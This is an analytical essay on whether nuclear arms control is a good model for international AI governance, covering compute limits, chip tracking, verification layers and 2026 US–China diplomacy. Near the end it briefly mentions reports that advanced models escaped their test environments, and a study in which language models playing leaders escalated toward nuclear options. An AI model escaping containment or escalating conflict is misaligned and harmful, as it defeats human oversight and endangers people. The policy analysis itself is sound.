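António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, has proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also cited the IAEA as a model, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that he has also suggested a counterpart to the American regulator of nuclear power plants.

The case for an international agency rests on the expense of training the most advanced models. Few companies can afford it, so inspectors would have a manageable number of sites to visit and could leave everyone else alone. The agency could also start small and gain powers later, as the IAEA did. Governments founded the IAEA eleven years before the NPT and strengthened its powers in the 1990s, after discovering what its inspectors had missed in Iraq.

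But an AI agency modeled closely on the IAEA would inspect the wrong countries. The NPT requires safeguards in non-nuclear states and exempts the five nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, where the most advanced AI models are made. Inspections of those two countries would have more in common with those under the INF Treaty, which let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other.

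Other proposals copy the bargain in the NPT. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested that only countries that regulate AI adequately should have powerful AI chips. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have the leading countries regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI, and together withhold chips from countries that stay out. Many governments would have reason to join, because they want the technology and cannot make the chips. They might also complain, as India and Brazil did in the 1960s, that a few advanced states were protecting their lead.

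In a 2025 study summarised by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. The history partly supports them, but the superpowers did not need equal forces to be vulnerable to each other. The United States was well ahead in strategic weapons when it signed the PTBT, so an AI agreement might not have to wait for China to catch up.

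The closest equivalent to a test ban is a limit on the size of training runs. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model above an agreed amount of compute. They would enforce it with chips designed not to exceed the limit, a worldwide register of chips, and controls on production and export. They argue that testing finished models is not enough, because testers can miss dangers nobody has thought of. Compute is easier to measure, and a limit on it takes effect before a dangerous model exists.

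In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took nuclear deterrence, rather than the treaties, as their model. They argued that if one country tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. It requires neither trust nor a treaty, because the major powers already have the means of sabotage, and a government that expects an attack has a reason to hold back or to show its rivals that its project is harmless.

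*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes MAIM as a prominent example of arms control, but MAIM contains no agreed limits. It also differs from mutual assured destruction, which threatens to punish an attack that would be hard to miss, and which works best when both sides' forces can survive one. Under MAIM, a government has to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds, and the rival's data centres have to stay vulnerable. A country that buried its data centres, or spread the work across many of them, would undermine deterrence much as McNamara thought a missile defence would. Its rival might then attack while it still could.

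Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent for MAIM, and a discouraging one. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq began enriching uranium in secret. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, inspectors could no longer account for the country's uranium. Bombing a data centre would not destroy the developers' knowledge or any copies of the weights kept elsewhere.

### Detecting a training run

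Instruments in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* points out that arms control has historically relied on things other countries could see, such as tests and numbers of weapons, and that an outside observer cannot see AI in use. Satellites can detect the heat from a large data centre, but neither the heat nor the centre's high electricity use shows what the chips are calculating.

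The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to perform 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, which Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible first limit. It assumes that each chip is rated at 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, about the speed of a leading chip in 2023, runs at 40 per cent of that speed, and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Chips | Time to reach the limit | Electricity |
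|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 140 megawatts |
| 20,000 | 14 days | 28 megawatts |
| 5,000 | 58 days | 7 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 289 days | 1.4 megawatts |

The largest of these sites would be hard to hide, but one with 5,000 chips uses no more power than many factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several sites of about this size could share a single training run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. The limit would also roll back what companies already do, rather than ban something new. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that limit in compute to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

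### Chips as the new uranium

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, because secret data centres are hard to find. Like enriched uranium, the chips are physical objects that are difficult to make and come from few suppliers. But they are not radioactive, so smuggled chips are harder to detect. The comparison also fails once a model has been trained, because its weights, unlike a bomb, can be copied, and a thief can run the copy on far fewer chips than the training took.

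Inspectors could account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. A data centre would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would check that too few unexplained hours remained for a forbidden training run. A site with 20,000 of the chips in the table has 14.4 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the accounts are accurate to within 3 per cent, the site could hide 432,000 chip-hours, enough for about 6 per cent of the limit. Seventeen such sites working together could therefore exceed the limit in a month, even though the amount hidden at each one seems tolerable. Plutonium accounts have the same weakness, since small losses at many plants can add up to enough for a bomb.

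### Private companies and changing software

Governments built the nuclear arsenals and still control them, while private companies lead the development of AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that these companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules. A company can also release a model to the public, and nothing similar happens with nuclear weapons.

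Private ownership alone is less of an obstacle to an AI agreement than it may seem. The NPT binds states, but it covers all peaceful nuclear activity in a country without nuclear weapons, including at privately owned plants. Governments make the companies admit inspectors. In 1967 the Euratom countries worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and the negotiators found a way to reassure them. AI companies have more to protect, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole product.

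The speed of change is a harder problem. Negotiating the NPT took several years, during which the basic design of a bomb changed little. An AI treaty that took as long could be out of date before anyone signed it. Suppose a treaty limits the compute used to train a model, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a model trained at the limit would be as capable as one that had first needed eight times as much compute. The 1974 limit on underground tests doesn't have this problem, because a 150-kiloton explosion is equally powerful in any year.

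Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly revise the limit. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without going back to the full Parliament. The nuclear treaties are poor models for this because they are hard to amend. Changes to the PTBT require the consent of its three original parties, and the NPT is even harder to change. To keep the limit current, the United States and China would have to let a committee tighten restrictions on their most valuable industry or renegotiate the limit every year or two.

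### The equivalent of underground testing

Even under a limit on training runs, developers could make a model more capable by training it further after the main run or by giving it more computing time for each question. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that an agreement may eventually have to cover both methods.

The PTBT reduced fallout even though the superpowers moved their tests underground, because almost all the fallout came from the tests it banned. A limit on training would target the harm less precisely, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous whether it acquired the ability during the main training run or afterwards. A partial limit might still have some value by slowing development and giving governments more time. But if developers moved their money to the methods that remained legal, the limit could delay dangerous models without preventing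 them.

### What inspectors could check now

Mauricio Baker made an early case for optimism in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). As Hatz summarises it, he argued that governments could reduce the problems of verifying an AI treaty to a level they had managed with nuclear weapons if they concentrated on hardware and developed verification methods in advance.

Later work is more detailed and more cautious about timing. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want an agreement but that some will try to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

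| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips have not moved | Possible immediately |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | False declarations or hidden sites | Little preparation needed, effectiveness uncertain |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | The chips cannot efficiently join a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology |
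| A secure device added to each chip | The chip is doing its declared work | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Security features inside the chip | A reliable record of the chip's activity | Unsolved technical problems, and possibly new chips |
| Re-running samples of declared work | The declaration is accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

The slow-link method uses the fact that chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip answering a question in text sends very little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a slow connection to everything outside. An outside link carrying one megabyte a second could send a couple of hundred thousand words each second, but one full update for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take more than two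 days. Even if developers compressed the update a hundredfold, sending it would take about half an hour, and a large training run needs thousands of updates. New training methods that exchange data less often would weaken this restriction.

All these methods have to reveal cheating without revealing too much else. Khrushchev refused inspectors because of the same trade-off. The secure devices could help by comparing a chip's memory with its declared task without showing either to the inspectors. A sensor at a Soviet missile factory did something similar under the INF Treaty. But governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the device, and Baker and colleagues think that determined states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. They recommend pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment.

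The events of 1958 support that advice, because the Geneva experts relied largely on data from one underground explosion, and new data soon contradicted their estimates. American and Chinese engineers could test chip monitoring long before their governments agree on what to limit, through joint trials like those held at the American and Soviet nuclear test sites in 1988.

Even perfect monitoring would only show that a country had kept to the technical rule. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with nuclear missiles, where inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons. Researchers are trying to infer what a model can do from its internal structure, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept. A treaty could therefore limit a country's use of compute more reliably than it could limit the danger its models pose.

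### Does the nuclear record deserve its reputation?

A *Foreign Affairs* article of September 2026, which Minval published in Russian, argues that the analogy overstates the success of nuclear arms control and understates how different AI is. It attributes the end of several weapons programmes to American pressure, high costs and changes of government, and notes that the treaties did not stop the countries most determined to have a bomb.

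The record supports most of this, though the article overstates what military force achieved when it credits Israeli bombing with destroying Iraq's programme. The article also emphasises luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons went to escort a U-2 that had strayed into Soviet airspace. A paper from OpenAI that treats the early Cold War as the closest parallel to AI also acknowledges the role of luck.

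These criticisms count strongly against the claim that treaties prevented nuclear war, but less against narrower claims. The PTBT kept the superpowers from returning to atmospheric testing, and the INF Treaty removed thousands of warheads. An advocate of an AI treaty can cite these examples without claiming that arms control prevented nuclear war.

The article also argues that AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima. According to Digi24's Romanian summary, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, recent reports that advanced models escaped their test environments are too remote from ordinary life to create lasting political pressure. But the attempt at international arms control that followed Hiroshima failed, and the first agreements came more than a decade later, after fallout had contaminated milk. The PTBT followed a near miss, the Cuban missile crisis. A serious AI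 accident might have a similar effect, though it would be reckless to plan on one.

Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds. She argues that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and lessons from past mistakes and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is reasonable, but a proposal can become easier to discuss without becoming more likely to work. Her selection of works also favours the analogy, because she included only those that used nuclear history to make recommendations, and people who thought the analogy useless had little reason to write such works.

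AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* raises what is probably the most important objection, that AI is a general-purpose technology. Governments lost little by giving up orbital bombs and seabed missiles, but limits on AI could affect medicine, industry and the armed forces at once. The nuclear powers kept their promises much better when doing so required little sacrifice. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the fact that AI could greatly increase a state's power.

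In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, the level of inspection needed to deter cheating depends heavily on the size of the prize. In the earlier example, cheating had a 10 per cent chance of success and the prize was worth 50. To deter cheating, inspectors had to catch about 11 per cent of failed attempts. If the prize is worth 200 and nothing else changes, they have to catch about 94 per cent. Above 210, no inspection is good enough, because the small chance of winning outweighs even certain punishment for failing. A government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance may value the prize that highly.

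If the winner might lose control of what it has built, winning is worth less and could even leave it worse off, so each government has its own reason to hold back. An agreement may therefore depend more on what Washington and Beijing believe about the danger than on how good the monitoring is. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, observes that they do not yet agree on which risks are the most serious. He thinks a grand treaty may be too ambitious but that doing nothing would be worse, since a model that helped terrorists would be dangerous whichever country it came from. The superpowers had a similar reason to cooperate on the NPT while they were competing almost everywhere else.

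### The diplomacy of 2026

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Like the hotline of 1963, the incident channel is cheap and limits no weapons. But China has often left American calls unanswered, and a government can report an AI incident only if the company involved has noticed it and told the authorities.

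Four days later, Trump and six American technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The testing moratorium of 1958 was also voluntary, but it had no outside auditors. No Chinese company signed the accord, so it gives neither government any assurance about the other.

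Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination within the industry, and eventually cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Kennedy had made a similar promise in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others held back. His promise stopped a specific activity that the Soviet Union could observe for itself. Evaluators inside a company might make a later limit on AI development easier to check, but they do not slow development by themselves.

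LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic rules would help, since a government cannot promise restraint on behalf of companies it does not control. But Baker and colleagues describe American and Chinese lawmakers backing away from strict rules because each side feared falling behind the other. If that fear is the main obstacle, the two governments may have to work on domestic rules and an international agreement at the same time.

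Some diplomats and campaigners are focusing on military uses. In June 2026 governments met in Geneva for the first discussion of military AI under United Nations auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). They exchanged views informally, whereas the experts who met in Geneva in 1958 had to answer a specific question about how to detect nuclear tests. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that in July a group of Nobel laureates and other experts called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations.

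Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear options. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. But the promise would be very hard to verify, since inspectors would need access to each country's most secret military systems.
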